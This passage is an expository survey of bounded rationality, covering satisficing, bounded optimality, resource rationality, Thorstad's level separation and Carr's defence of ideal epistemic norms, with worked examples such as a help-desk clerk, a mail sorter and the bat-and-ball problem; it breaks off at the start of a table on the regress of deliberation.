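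A dispute about taxi drivers shows how the standard works. In 1997 Colin Camerer and colleagues suggested that drivers go home once they have earned a target amount for the day. Suppose a driver's target is $200, and he can earn $40 an hour on a busy day and $20 on a quiet one. He works five hours on the busy day and ten on the quiet one, and earns $400. If he had worked seven and a half hours on each, he would have earned $450 in the same total time. The target is therefore a poor rule if a busy morning predicts a busy afternoon, but it costs him nothing on average if one hour's earnings don't help predict the next hour's. When Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs examined drivers' records in 2020, they found that hourly earnings were barely predictable, and that most drivers seemed to stop after a fixed number of hours or a fixed income.

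So the satisficer does have a standard, and facts about the environment can show that a particular aspiration level is foolish. This concedes part of the objection. If one rule is better than another because it earns more, then the rule that earns most is the best, and someone choosing among rules has a reason to maximise. But the satisficer can still deny that the agent must know which rule is best, or have compared them all, before its reasoning counts as good.

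### What Simon meant

Several schools claim Simon as their founder. In *Herbert Simon's spell on judgment and decision making*, Katsikopoulos and Lan (2011) say that Simon wanted to understand how people decide and to find out whether the same processes lead to good decisions. His chess research mainly served the first aim, while comparisons of methods such as Take The Best and regression serve the second.

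Some economists, including Thomas Sargent, took Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" to mean optimising with the costs of search included. Simon rejected this reading, though his own optimal policy for the house seller gave it some support. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compared people's judgments with the rules of probability and expected utility, and treated the departures as errors. Artinger and colleagues argue that this also differs from Simon's purpose, because he was interested in situations where the conditions for applying those rules don't hold.

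Simon's own usage added to the confusion. In 1976 he described a method he had helped to develop for setting a factory's production level. The method assumed that costs followed a simple quadratic formula, which made the best plan easy to compute and meant that the planner needed only average forecasts. Simon and his colleagues claimed only that the plan was better than the factory would have managed without the method, not that it was the best one for the real factory. He called this satisficing too, so on his wider usage a manager who runs an optimisation program on a simplified model is satisficing. Artinger and colleagues describe a different broad sense, which they found in Simon's later writings but not in his early ones. In that sense, any method that does not optimise counts as satisficing, which would exclude the manager because the program optimises.

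Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, distinguishes between Simon's two main terms. He argues that "bounded rationality", which first appeared in print in 1957, is essentially negative, because it means that people cannot do what the classical theory requires but leaves open what they do instead. "Procedural rationality" covers Simon's positive account, in which people search for options and stop when they find a satisfactory one. Simon often blurred the two, but in his autobiography he agreed that the case for bounded rationality had been largely negative. Barros suggests that the vagueness of "bounded rationality" helped make it popular, since economists with very different models could all adopt it.

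Two investors may be equally unable to work out the best portfolio, so the rationality of both is bounded. Suppose one picks shares at random, while the other checks a few funds against sensible requirements and buys the first that meets them all. Only the second is procedurally rational in Simon's sense. But Doyle's version of procedural rationality would require her, or whoever designed her method, to consider the value of her time, and she may never have done so.

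## The view that the best program should be chosen

The investor who buys the first fund that meets her list of requirements may never consider what her time is worth, but an adviser could have considered it once for her when drawing up the list. This suggests a third view of good reasoning, on which an agent reasons well if the whole program that governs how it thinks and acts is the best one it could run, whether or not that program ever calculates if more thinking is worth the time.

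### From single computations to whole programs

Suppose a clerk at a help desk can answer a question from memory or check the manual first. Checking takes time worth 3 points and improves the answer by 8 points if the question is hard and by 1 point if it is easy. Half the questions are hard, but telling which ones takes time worth 2 points per question.

| Program | Average gain over answering from memory |
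|---|---|
| Always answer from memory | 0 |
| Always look in the manual | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 − 3 = 1.5 |
| Tell the kinds apart, then look up only the hard ones | 0.5 × (8 − 3) − 2 = 0.5 |

The clerk should look everything up, although this wastes 2 points on every easy question. A clerk who calculated the value of each computation could reach the same conclusion, but would use up time reaching it again for every question, whereas a supervisor can work it out once. If telling the kinds apart took time worth only half a point, the third program would gain 2 points and be the best. So on this view, a program should include reasoning about its own reasoning only if that improves the overall result.

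Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for making the best use of computation, given assumptions about the problems a system will face and the resources it will have. Russell and Subramanian defined the idea precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They argue that designers control programs, which then generate the actions and computations, so no program may be able to meet a standard applied directly to actions or computations.

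### Agent functions, programs and machines

Their definition relies on three concepts:

- An agent function gives the agent's action at each moment, for every possible history of observations up to that moment. The action may be to do nothing, for example because the agent is still thinking.
- A machine, M, runs a program one time step at a time. At each step it takes the program, the agent's internal state and the latest observation, and produces a new internal state and an action.
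- A program, l, is a set of instructions that M can run. Running l on M produces one particular agent function.

The machine is like the unchangeable part of a constitution in Doyle's sense, because it determines what the agent can do but not what the agent does.

Many agent functions are impossible to produce on a given machine. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move, but Russell and Subramanian say it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Its agent function is therefore very poor, consisting mostly of doing nothing until time runs out.

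A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program that its machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L_M

Here L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and "argmax" means the program that gives the highest value. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of running l on M in those environments.

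At least one best program always exists for a computer with limited memory. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold only 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. That number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, and in any finite set of programs at least one does at least as well as all the others. Without the memory limit, there could be an endless series of ever better programs and no best one.

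### A mail sorter that doesn't reason about its reasoning

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads each letter's postcode and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. Suppose network A takes 2 seconds and is right 60 per cent of the time, B takes 5 seconds and is right 80 per cent, and C takes 8 seconds and is right 90 per cent. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other letter 0. When the machine has to act, it uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

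| Time pressure | Best program | Expected value per letter |
|---|---|---|
| The next letter always arrives after 8 seconds | C alone | 0.90 |
| Each second reduces the value by 0.05 | B alone | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the first 10 seconds | A, then B | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54 |

In the last case, A alone would yield 0.48 and B alone 0.40. Running A first means the sorter usually has some answer when the next letter arrives.

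Russell and Subramanian proved that a single network is always enough when the deadline is known or each second has a fixed cost. They derived methods for finding the best sequence of networks for uncertain deadlines and tested them in a simulation with 40 networks. The sorter performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

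The sorter's designer has already worked out the best order in which to run its networks. The sorter runs them in that order until the next letter arrives, and makes no decisions about how long to compute.

### How it differs from Type 2 rationality

Russell and Subramanian take Good's Type 2 rationality to mean that, for each decision, the agent should carry out the best deliberation available, taking into account the resources each option uses. They acknowledge that Good may have meant something else.

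On their reading of Type 2 rationality, the clerk should look up the hard questions and answer the easy ones from memory, for an average gain of 2.5. No program available to the clerk gains that much, because telling hard questions from easy ones takes time worth 2 points. The best program gains 1.5. Type 2 rationality leaves out the computation needed to choose the right deliberation, while bounded optimality includes it, because any computation a program performs affects how well the program does.

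The two standards coincide if the designer is building an agent for a single decision in a single situation. If the clerk will face only one question, and the supervisor knows that it is hard, the best deliberation is to look in the manual and the best program is an instruction to do so. The standards differ when one program must handle many situations that it cannot tell apart without effort.

### Programs that need only a faster machine

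The exact best program can depend on trivial details, such as whether a chip multiplies in one step or two. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors when they compare the running times of algorithms. Russell and Subramanian do the same with asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program l′ does on the original machine:

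V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n) for every l′ and every n above some n₀

Here n measures how complex the environment is, and V\* is the program's worst result in environments of that complexity. The definition gives the program a faster machine instead of more time, because extra time would remove the deadlines the program is supposed to handle.

Under this weaker standard, one can construct a single program that works for every deadline. The program uses the doubling schedule that turns a contract algorithm into an anytime one. For each time allowance, it runs the best program for a deadline of that length, starting with an allowance too short for any useful computation.

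Suppose an interruption comes at time t, and let T be the first allowance in the series that is at least as long as t. The previous allowance, T/2, was shorter than t, so T is less than 2t. The run with allowance T gives an answer at least as good as any program could have given by t, since a program that finishes by t also finishes by T. The runs up to and including this one take T + T/2 + T/4 and so on, which totals less than 2T and therefore less than 4t. A machine four times faster would therefore have the answer before t.

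If each allowance were r times the previous one, the same steps would give a factor of r²/(r − 1). This factor is lowest when r is 2, and tripling the allowance each time would raise it to 4.5.

With successive allowances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the mail sorter would run nothing in the first, A in the second and third, and C in the fourth. When the next letter arrives at a random time within 10 seconds, C finishes too late to help, so the expected value is 0.48 instead of the best possible 0.54. On a machine four times faster, the expected value rises to 0.78, although a program designed for that machine could reach 0.80.

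The construction also needs a way to stop when nothing interrupts it, as when each second of running time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount. Russell and Subramanian have it stop at an aspiration level, equal to the quality that the best program would reach under that time penalty. The aspiration level is Simon's device, but someone has to calculate it in advance.

### Paying for complexity

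Bounded optimality limits the programs an agent can run but doesn't charge for running them. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass attach a price to each program instead. In the model that Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, set out, the agent chooses a Turing machine, which is a standard mathematical model of a program. Each machine has a complexity, which can stand for its running time, its memory use, its size or even how hard it is to think of. The expected utility of choosing machine M is

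EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

where the sum runs over states of the world s and inputs t. O is the machine's output, C is its complexity, and u is the agent's utility given both.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates this with a game in which a player sees a large number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Guessing is better than declining only if the player is more than 99.9 per cent sure. Computing the answer earns at most $1 more than declining, so the player should decline if the computation costs more than $1.

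An agent that must decide whether a number is prime cannot just choose the best machine for that number. If the number is prime, the best machine prints "prime" and stops, but the agent doesn't know to choose it without knowing that the number is prime. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes two solutions. The agent can choose a machine before seeing the number, or the model can include impossible states, as Lipman's does. Bounded optimality takes the first approach by judging a program over many environments.

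In the model, information can also have value just because it makes a computation easier. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. In the standard theory, learning the first 20 digits is worthless, because it reveals nothing about the secret. But it cuts the number of possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. At a million tries a second, trying them all would take about a second instead of nearly 13 days.

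Halpern and Pass also use it to explain why people who hear the same evidence can end up further apart. Suppose each piece of evidence doubles the odds for the side it supports, and two jurors each stop listening at odds of 8 to 1, when taking in another piece is no longer worth the effort. One starts at 2 to 1 for guilt and the other at 2 to 1 for innocence. The first two pieces point to guilt and the next four to innocence. The first juror reaches 8 to 1 for guilt after two pieces and stops, while the second keeps listening and ends at 8 to 1 for innocence. If the first juror had heard everything, both would have leaned towards innocence. So polarisation can result from sensibly saving effort, though the model doesn't show that this is its usual cause.

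### Icard's resource rationality

The philosopher Thomas Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, brings the two approaches together. The value of a program π is

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U(π) is how well the agent does at its task by running π, and C(π) is the cost of the resources π uses. A program is resource rational to the extent that V(π) is high, so rationality comes in degrees. What Icard calls the cost-theoretic approach estimates C(π) in detail, as Halpern and Pass do. His "panoramic" approach counts every program within a given set as affordable and compares them only by U(π), which is how Russell and Subramanian's definition works.

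Icard argues that the cost of a mental resource is what the agent could have gained by using it for something else. The 3 points that the clerk loses by looking in the manual may represent the delay to other callers. If the supervisor's model already includes the queue of callers, the supervisor should not also charge for the time, because that would count the same loss twice. But time and energy usually have too many uses to list, so a price is a convenient substitute for the list.

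His framework can include satisficing as a special case. If U treats every program that guarantees a certain aspiration level as equally good, any of them will do. Simon's followers could accept this description, but it leaves open their question of how a person finds such a program.

### Whether anyone can find the best program

Nobody could try all the programs that fit into 8 megabytes. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, objects that the burden of computation has been "merely shifted" to the designer. Choosing the program that plays the best possible speed chess on a given computer may be as intractable as finding the ideal strategy, and the designer's resources are limited too. Icard reports a related argument that evolution faces the same obstacle, since a problem too hard for any feasible computation is also too hard for natural selection.

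Halpern and Pass don't reduce a player's payoff for the effort of finding the best machine. They say the model suits players with enough experience to know how every machine behaves, which greatly restricts where it applies.

One reply is that a designer can restrict the search. Russell and Subramanian considered only sequences of ready-made networks, and for some distributions of deadlines, the computation needed to find the best sequence grows only with the square of the number of networks. They also proved that learning the networks from experience lowers the program's quality by a limited amount. If each learned network is within 0.02 of the best for its running time, and each estimate of a network's quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the best possible one. They concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve in larger classes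 of programs. Hüllermeier and colleagues suspect that existing tools for automated machine learning don't provably achieve it either.

Repeated use can also make up for the time the designer spends. Suppose the supervisor spends time worth 300 points working out that the clerk, who would otherwise have answered from memory, should always use the manual. The gain from using the manual makes up for that time after 200 questions. This reply is weaker for someone who has to design a method for a single decision.

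Icard's more general reply is that his formula is a way to assess programs from outside, and the agent doesn't have to maximise it or even know about it. Such a standard can be useful even when nobody knows the best program, because the supervisor can find out which of two programs is better by trying both. But the supervisor can't tell how far the better one falls short of the maximum without knowing what the maximum is.

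### Best for which environments, and on which machine

If nine questions in ten were easy, always looking in the manual would lose the clerk 1.3 points a question, and answering from memory would be best. Whether the clerk's program is best therefore depends on which questions we count. The help desk can find this out by keeping records of the questions it gets, but a person deciding whether to emigrate has no obvious set of environments in which to compare programs.

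The boundary between program and machine raises a similar problem. If a person's present habits count as part of the machine, hardly any other programs are available and almost everyone is close to optimal, but if only the anatomy of the brain counts, almost everyone falls far short. An engineer knows what the hardware is. A psychologist has to decide what to count as the machine, and could choose it, the environments and the costs so that almost any behaviour counts as optimal.

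Icard accepts that verdicts about how well an agent could do are conditional on how its task and constraints are described, and that a different description may lead to a different verdict. He adds that researchers can limit the freedom to invent penalties for using resources by applying one conversion rate between resources and utility to every program they compare. When the aim is to explain how people think, the description also has to match something in their evolution, development or learning that could have produced a good program. These restrictions help, but they don't determine a single correct description.

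Other agents create a further difficulty, because their programs are part of each agent's environment. Halpern and Pass consider rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for choosing at random. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and avoids the penalty, so neither player should randomise. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching. So no pair of programs exists in which each is the best response to the other, even though each player has a best program against any given opponent.

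### Judging the agent or its designer

Tash argues that an agent running a fixed algorithm doesn't really choose anything. The designer chooses the algorithm, so the requirements of rationality apply to the designer's choice. On his account, rationality is a relationship between an agent and an outside designer. But only another outsider can judge whether the designer used time well, so this view may move the regress rather than end it.

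This is no objection in the case of the mail sorter, since everyone agrees that its designers deserve the credit. It matters more for people, who had no designer. If someone's upbringing gave them an excellent program, then by this standard they reason well, even though they did nothing to acquire it.

Icard replies that his conception of rationality covers only what makes things go well for an agent, so it isn't meant to assign credit. He also suggests treating programs as habits of mind that a person might cultivate. For example, someone who trains themselves to check important emails before sending them acts as the designer of their own later behaviour. It is uncertain how far people can retrain themselves this way, and Icard claims only that knowing which habits are good may help them to a limited extent.

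Bounded optimality doesn't excuse foolish acts just because they follow from good rules. Suppose the clerk notices at once that a question is easy but looks in the manual anyway because that is the rule. Icard, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, distinguishes not trying to maximise from deliberately choosing a worse option when a better one is in plain view, and the clerk does the second. If the clerk can sometimes recognise an easy question without extra effort, a program that skips the manual on those occasions is better than one that always uses it.

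When the clerk cannot tell, following the rule is right by this standard even if the answer is wrong. The caller who gets it can still reasonably describe the answer as a mistake, but a standard that applies only to programs provides no basis for that criticism.

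## The view that the ideal remains the standard for choices

On a fourth view, limits on time, memory and computation affect how an agent should reason, but its choices still have to meet the ideal standard. An agent could then reason as well as its limits allow and still choose irrationally. The help-desk caller could justifiably call a wrong answer a mistake, even if the clerk followed the best available rule.

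### A hotel room and a baseball bat

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad describes a traveller who needs a hotel room for a conference. She has four conditions: a price under $150, a location no more than five miles from the venue, a rating of three stars or better, and a continental breakfast. She is a satisficer, so she books the first room she finds that meets all four conditions. One excellent room costs $100, exceeds most of her requirements and comes with a very good rewards programme, but she rejects it because it is six miles away. She ends up booking a barely adequate room for nearly $150.

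She goes wrong because, like the flat-hunter who set separate levels for rent, distance and quiet, she doesn't let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. She also treats prices of $149, $100 and $1 alike and ignores anything that isn't on her list.

The traveller had seen both rooms, and by her own preferences the one she rejected was better. This differs from the bad luck of a doctor who picks the more promising treatment and sees it fail. If someone pointed out that the other room was better, she would probably change her booking. Yet she may have had good reason to choose as she did. If comparing all the rooms carefully would improve her booking by $20 on average but take an evening she values at $60, satisficing is the better method by $40 on average, even if on this trip it led her to pass over a room worth $70 more to her.

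Thorstad's other main case is about a belief. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many highly intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. People make the mistake by treating "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "costs $1.00", which turns the problem into an easy subtraction.

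Thorstad cites evidence that people notice the risk of error, which counts against blaming inattention. They take longer over problems with a tempting wrong answer than over similar problems without one, and they feel less sure of their answers. Giving the quick answer anyway can be sensible. Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points, and a check that catches every error takes effort worth 1 point. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 10 per cent. Someone who correctly puts the chance at 8 per cent should trust the quick answer, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Thorstad thinks the evidence suggests that people control their reasoning sensibly in this problem, but the puzzle requires only that they could.

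### Attempts to remove the conflict

The economist Frank Knight accepted the conflict. Thorstad quotes his 1921 remark that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is not worth the effort. This fits the traveller, who had good reason to risk a poor booking. If Knight meant the remark literally, though, he was both recommending and condemning the same thing. The paradox disappears if he meant that cutting deliberation short is rational but the resulting choice may be irrational, because these are judgments about two different things.

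Simon's followers usually avoid the conflict by holding that an act is as rational as the deliberation that produced it. If satisficing was a rational way for the traveller to choose, it was rational to book whichever room she found that way. Thorstad calls this the way of indirection and describes it as the orthodox answer among theorists of bounded rationality. The argument for it is that limits on time and effort matter mainly while people are deciding, and that a person can do no more to choose well than deliberate well. A critic who calls the booking irrational, but admits that no other method would have served the traveller better, seems to offer her no criticism she can use.

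The bat-and-ball problem is harder for Simon's followers. If people control their reasoning rationally when they trust the shortcut, then by the same principle the shortcut is rational, and so is the belief that the ball costs 10 cents, even though it contradicts the facts in the question. A follower of Simon could instead say that acts and beliefs are rational if they come from rational deliberation, but that deliberation itself has to be reliable. Misreading the question would then be poor deliberation, and the belief would be irrational. This verdict is more plausible, but it leaves unclear why good deliberation can make an act rational while good control of deliberation can't make the deliberation rational.

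Other philosophers lower the standard for acts. Michael Slote proposed in 1984 that an act is right if it is good enough, even if another would have been better. Slote treats satisficing as a standard for judging acts, whereas the traveller uses it as a method of choosing. Thorstad illustrates the appeal of Slote's idea with a shopper facing a shelf of artisanal vinegars. If only the best bottle counted as a rational choice, the shopper would have to spend half an hour on vinegar or run a substantial risk of choosing irrationally. If any affordable bottle of the right kind will do, the shopper can pick one and leave. By the same standard, the traveller's room is good enough, so neither her method nor her booking is irrational.

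Slote's own example shows the problem with this lower standard. A woman asks a price for her house that she considers satisfactory, although she could get more with no extra delay or uncertainty. Slote would allow it. Thorstad objects that she is turning down free money, which she could at least give to charity. Unlike the vinegar shopper, who would have to spend time finding a better bottle, she has no excuse. So a standard meant to allow for people's limits also permits waste that those limits don't explain. The lower standard also doesn't remove every conflict, since "10 cents" is not a good enough answer to the question, even if it was sensible not to check.

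Thorstad also argues that people usually withdraw such answers when they see the mistake, which they would have no reason to do if the answers had been rational. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who withdraws an answer after seeing the sum has learned something, and can consistently think that the answer was reasonable until then.

### Judging each level separately

Thorstad's own solution, which he calls level separation, is to judge the act, the deliberation and the control of deliberation separately. Each is rational if no alternative of the same kind has higher expected utility. We compare the traveller's booking with other bookings, and satisficing with other ways of choosing a room. The verdicts can differ because the effort of comparing rooms counts against a careful method but doesn't affect how good a room is.

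| What we judge | The hotel room | The bat and ball |
|---|---|---|
| Act or belief | Irrational, because another room was better on the traveller's own information | Irrational, because the answer contradicts the question |
| Deliberation | Rational, if comparing every room would take more effort than it was worth | Irrational, because the shortcut is unreliable for this problem |
| Control of deliberation | Rational, if the traveller had no sign that her method was going wrong | Rational, if checking every quick answer would take too much effort |

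Thorstad can therefore accept that a rational method sometimes leads to irrational acts, while denying that it is ever rational to act irrationally. He uses the same distinction between methods and acts to answer the regress problem.

He also wants philosophers to attend to how people decide at least as much as to what they decide. He imagines a mother who is so busy working out how to pay for food and electricity that she borrows more than she can repay, and her family loses its home. Suppose someone thinks that people should become homeless only through their own irrational choices. If this person judges the mother by the loan, they would say she has no claim to be housed. But if they judge her by how she divided her attention, which she did as well as she could, they would say it is unfair to leave her homeless.

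Thorstad also uses the mother's case against lower standards. He argues that her family can blame her for the loan, and that she would not be blameworthy if she had acted rationally. But many people would say her circumstances excuse her. Level separation doesn't depend on the claim about blame, because a choice can be irrational without being anyone's fault.

In Syndicate's symposium on Thorstad's work, Jeremy Shipley notes that theories which judge everything directly often give conflicting verdicts at different levels. He suggests that whether this is a defect may depend on whether we expect a theory to resolve dilemmas or only to reveal them. In the hotel case, the conflict does little harm because the verdicts are useful at different times. The traveller should follow her method while she is searching. If she later notices that the room she rejected was better and can cancel her booking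 without a fee, she should cancel.

### How limits can excuse a failure

Defenders of ideal norms for belief also think that someone can fall short of these norms without reasoning badly for a human. Jennifer Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, argues that norms such as logical omniscience, perfectly coherent probabilities and never forgetting evidence apply to us even though no human satisfies them.

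Her argument depends on how the word "ought" works. On the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account, what someone ought to do depends on which facts we hold fixed and how we rank possibilities from best to worst. The person ought to do whatever they do in the best possibilities that those facts leave open.

Carr imagines Kerry, whose library books are due at 6:00 p.m. Kerry ought to return them by then. But if it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and the deadline is still 6:00. The second assumes that she will be late.

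Carr treats belief in the same way. People ought never to forget evidence, but if they have forgotten some, they ought to believe what the rest supports. When we hold someone's limits fixed, we set aside the best possibilities but rank the rest as before. A forgetful person who goes by the remaining evidence is like Kerry paying her fine. Kerry is doing the best she still can, but her books are still late. A person's limits can excuse a failure such as forgetting evidence, but it still counts as a failure.

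### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Critics object that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is required to do the impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which someone tries to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. There are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false to check, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls this the number of pairs of beliefs, but there are only 9,730 pairs.) If people ought to do only what they can, it seems they need not make sure that all their beliefs are consistent.

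This is a good argument against anyone who blames people for falling short of the ideal or tells them to carry out the full check. Carr answers that "can", like "ought", depends on what we hold fixed. She can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend in the sense that her skeleton would allow it after a few years of stretching, but not in the sense that she could do it now, because she would fall. If we hold human memory and speed fixed, nobody can be logically omniscient, and it isn't true that anyone ought to be. If we hold no mental limits fixed, the principle requires little more than that logical omniscience be possible at all.

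Ordinary judgments give Carr some support, because people sometimes think a norm still applies to someone who cannot meet it. For example, people with somatoparaphrenia have the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else. They keep the belief even after seeing proof that it is false, and in one sense they cannot give it up, but most of us would still call it irrational.

The objection hardly affects Thorstad's two cases, because the traveller could have booked the better room and most people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong could do the sum. The objection is much more serious for Lipman's bet, which pays $200 if a 500-digit number is not prime. Suppose the number is not prime, and someone who cannot work this out takes a guaranteed $100 instead. He could have taken the bet, but he had no way to know that he should. His choice is irrational by the ideal standard, but this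 is a very unusual use of the word.

Thorstad's standard for acts faces the same difficulty, because expected utility depends on whose probabilities we use. The man chose irrationally if we use the probabilities of someone who knows all of mathematics, but he may not have if we use his own. Thorstad's practice of judging people's reasons by their total evidence doesn't settle which probabilities to use, because the man's evidence already includes the number itself.

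Carr also challenges her critics to say which limits should lower the standard. People usually make allowances for poor memory and slow calculation, but not for prejudice or overrating their own driving. The excusable limits aren't distinguished by being universal, since many biases are just as widespread. They aren't distinguished by being beyond our control either, since people can improve their memory and logic with practice. Carr concludes that convention or context determines where the line falls. She argues that only ideal norms are "normatively robust", meaning that they don't depend on convention and their meaning doesn't shift significantly with context.

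Carr imagines a reasoner who goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares (counting zero as a square). The inference is valid, so an ideal reasoner could make it. Most people would say that the imagined reasoner made a lucky guess and was not entitled to the belief. Carr builds on an explanation by Sinan Dogramaci. People learn a great deal from one another, so they need shared standards of reasoning. They can agree on only a small set of rules that everyone can follow, and which set they adopt is partly arbitrary.

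This argument also makes the ideal less useful. If only the top of the ranking is free of convention, the ideal doesn't determine which of two imperfect reasoners is better. Carr accepts that getting closer to the ideal may not always be an improvement. Similarly, when a treatment combines two drugs, a patient who cannot take one of them may do worse on the other alone than on neither, even though taking one is closer to the full treatment. Carr also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's objection to ideal theories of politics, which is that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. She replies that only the ideal reveals the fundamental nature of good belief. But we may not need to know that to compare two imperfect reasoners.

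*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) uses Carr's concern with robustness against her, arguing that anyone who wants robust norms has to confirm that the central results of idealised epistemology also hold in other contexts, and that understanding the fundamental nature of these norms requires the methods of non-ideal epistemology. The less-is-more results give good reason to check, since they show that extra information can harm a limited reasoner though it never harms an ideal one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physicists who begin with frictionless models add friction later, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final.

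### Norms for believing and norms for inquiring

Carr's norms are about what to believe on the evidence one has, whereas the control of reasoning is about how to inquire. Jane Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that familiar norms for belief conflict with norms for inquiry, or "zetetic" norms. One norm for belief is that people may form any belief for which they have excellent evidence, while a norm for inquiry is that people who want to answer a question ought to take the necessary steps.

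Suppose an official is counting ballots in a crowded hall. She has excellent evidence about the colour of every coat in the room, so she may form a belief about each one under the norm for belief. But she will lose count if she does, so she should not under the norm for inquiry. Friedman thinks there are many ways to reconcile the two kinds of norm, but that current epistemology leaves too little room for norms of inquiry.

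Thorstad (2021), in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, replies that the norms apply to different questions. The official's evidence determines what she should believe about a coat if she considers it, while her task determines whether she should consider it. Arianna Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, similarly argues that norms of inquiry are practical and not distinctively epistemic.

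*Inquiry Under Bounds* (Thorstad 2024) develops a full theory of how limited agents should inquire. On this theory, an inquiry is right if no alternative would promote more value, judged by the person's evidence. It is rational if the person also responds correctly to the reasons for it. Value includes knowledge and understanding as well as practical benefits. Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem therefore believes something the evidence rules out, but may have been right to stop thinking.

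Thorstad denies that inquiry has epistemic norms of its own. In the Syndicate discussion, Alexandra Peláez objects that inquiry has internal standards. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but someone can still do it well or badly. Someone choosing a cereal goes wrong if they start comparing scissors, for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Thorstad replies that such standards may well exist, but that a standard for good inquiry doesn't by itself show whether people should follow it. He adds that choosing a cereal is a practical matter, so the example doesn't show that the standards are epistemic.

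Z Quanbeck raises a different objection. Thorstad wants to show that many apparent biases are rational, but he also requires people to do whatever promotes the most value, including value for others. By that standard, reading celebrity gossip is irrational for someone who could be learning how to do more good, however sensibly they read it, and most people are highly irrational inquirers. Quanbeck suggests recognising several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry can be rational as a way of gaining knowledge or pursuing one's own goals even if something else would have been better overall.

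Thorstad replies that every maximising theory is hard to comply with, and that people often find good options even when they can't find the best one. He says adding more kinds of rationality could make the theory more demanding. For example, he could learn more by copying the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth, but he doesn't want a separate kind of rationality that requires him to. This reply answers only part of Quanbeck's objection. Evidence that a shortcut saves effort shows that it is a good way to answer a question, but not that the person should have been asking that question.

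Shipley accepts Thorstad's separation of belief from inquiry but suggests that practical concerns can affect how much evidence a belief needs. A waiter's word may be enough for most diners to believe that a dish contains no nuts, but not for someone with a severe allergy. Thorstad says that his theory is compatible with this view and with its denial.

### Disagreements about the word and disagreements about what to do

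Knight, Simon's followers and Thorstad can all agree that satisficing was a good method for the traveller, that the rejected room was better and that she should switch if she notices in time. Simon's followers have as much reason as Thorstad to look for a better method, such as accepting a slightly longer journey when the room is much cheaper. So the dispute is largely about whether to call her booking "rational", although the word matters if an institution uses it to decide who deserves help, as the mother's case shows.

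Carr and her critics can likewise give a forgetful person the same advice, to go by the evidence that remains. They disagree about whether the person has still failed, and whether the ideal is more fundamental than other standards. The ballot official doesn't need to settle Friedman's puzzle, since everyone would tell her to keep counting. Even Shipley's proposal needn't change what the diner does, since whether or not someone with a severe allergy already has enough evidence for belief, they should ask the kitchen.

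Thorstad would tell the house seller to ask for more, and Slote would not. This disagreement matters only when a better option would take no extra time or effort. Whether to count other people's interests makes a larger difference, because it affects which questions are worth thinking about. Someone who counts them fully may have to give up many harmless inquiries that someone who counts only their own goals might keep.

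Advice for limited people also depends on whether they should try to get closer to the ideal. If removing an inconsistency always makes someone a better reasoner, people have a reason to look for inconsistencies even in beliefs they never use. If it doesn't always help, they should spend time looking only where a contradiction might lead them to a bad decision.

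## Whether deciding how to think leads to an infinite regress

A person who looks for contradictions only where one might lead to a bad decision has to decide where to look, and that decision takes thought too. They could also think about how much thought to give it, then about how to settle that question, and so on without end. Any theory on which agents should control their own reasoning has to address this regress.

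### A ladder of decisions

Thorstad illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the basic problem, D₀, the options are sums of money. But the saver can deliberate before picking a sum, and adding the ways she could deliberate to her options gives a larger problem, D₁. She could also think about which of these ways to use, which gives D₂, and so on.

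| Problem | What it adds to the options | Example |
|---|---|---|
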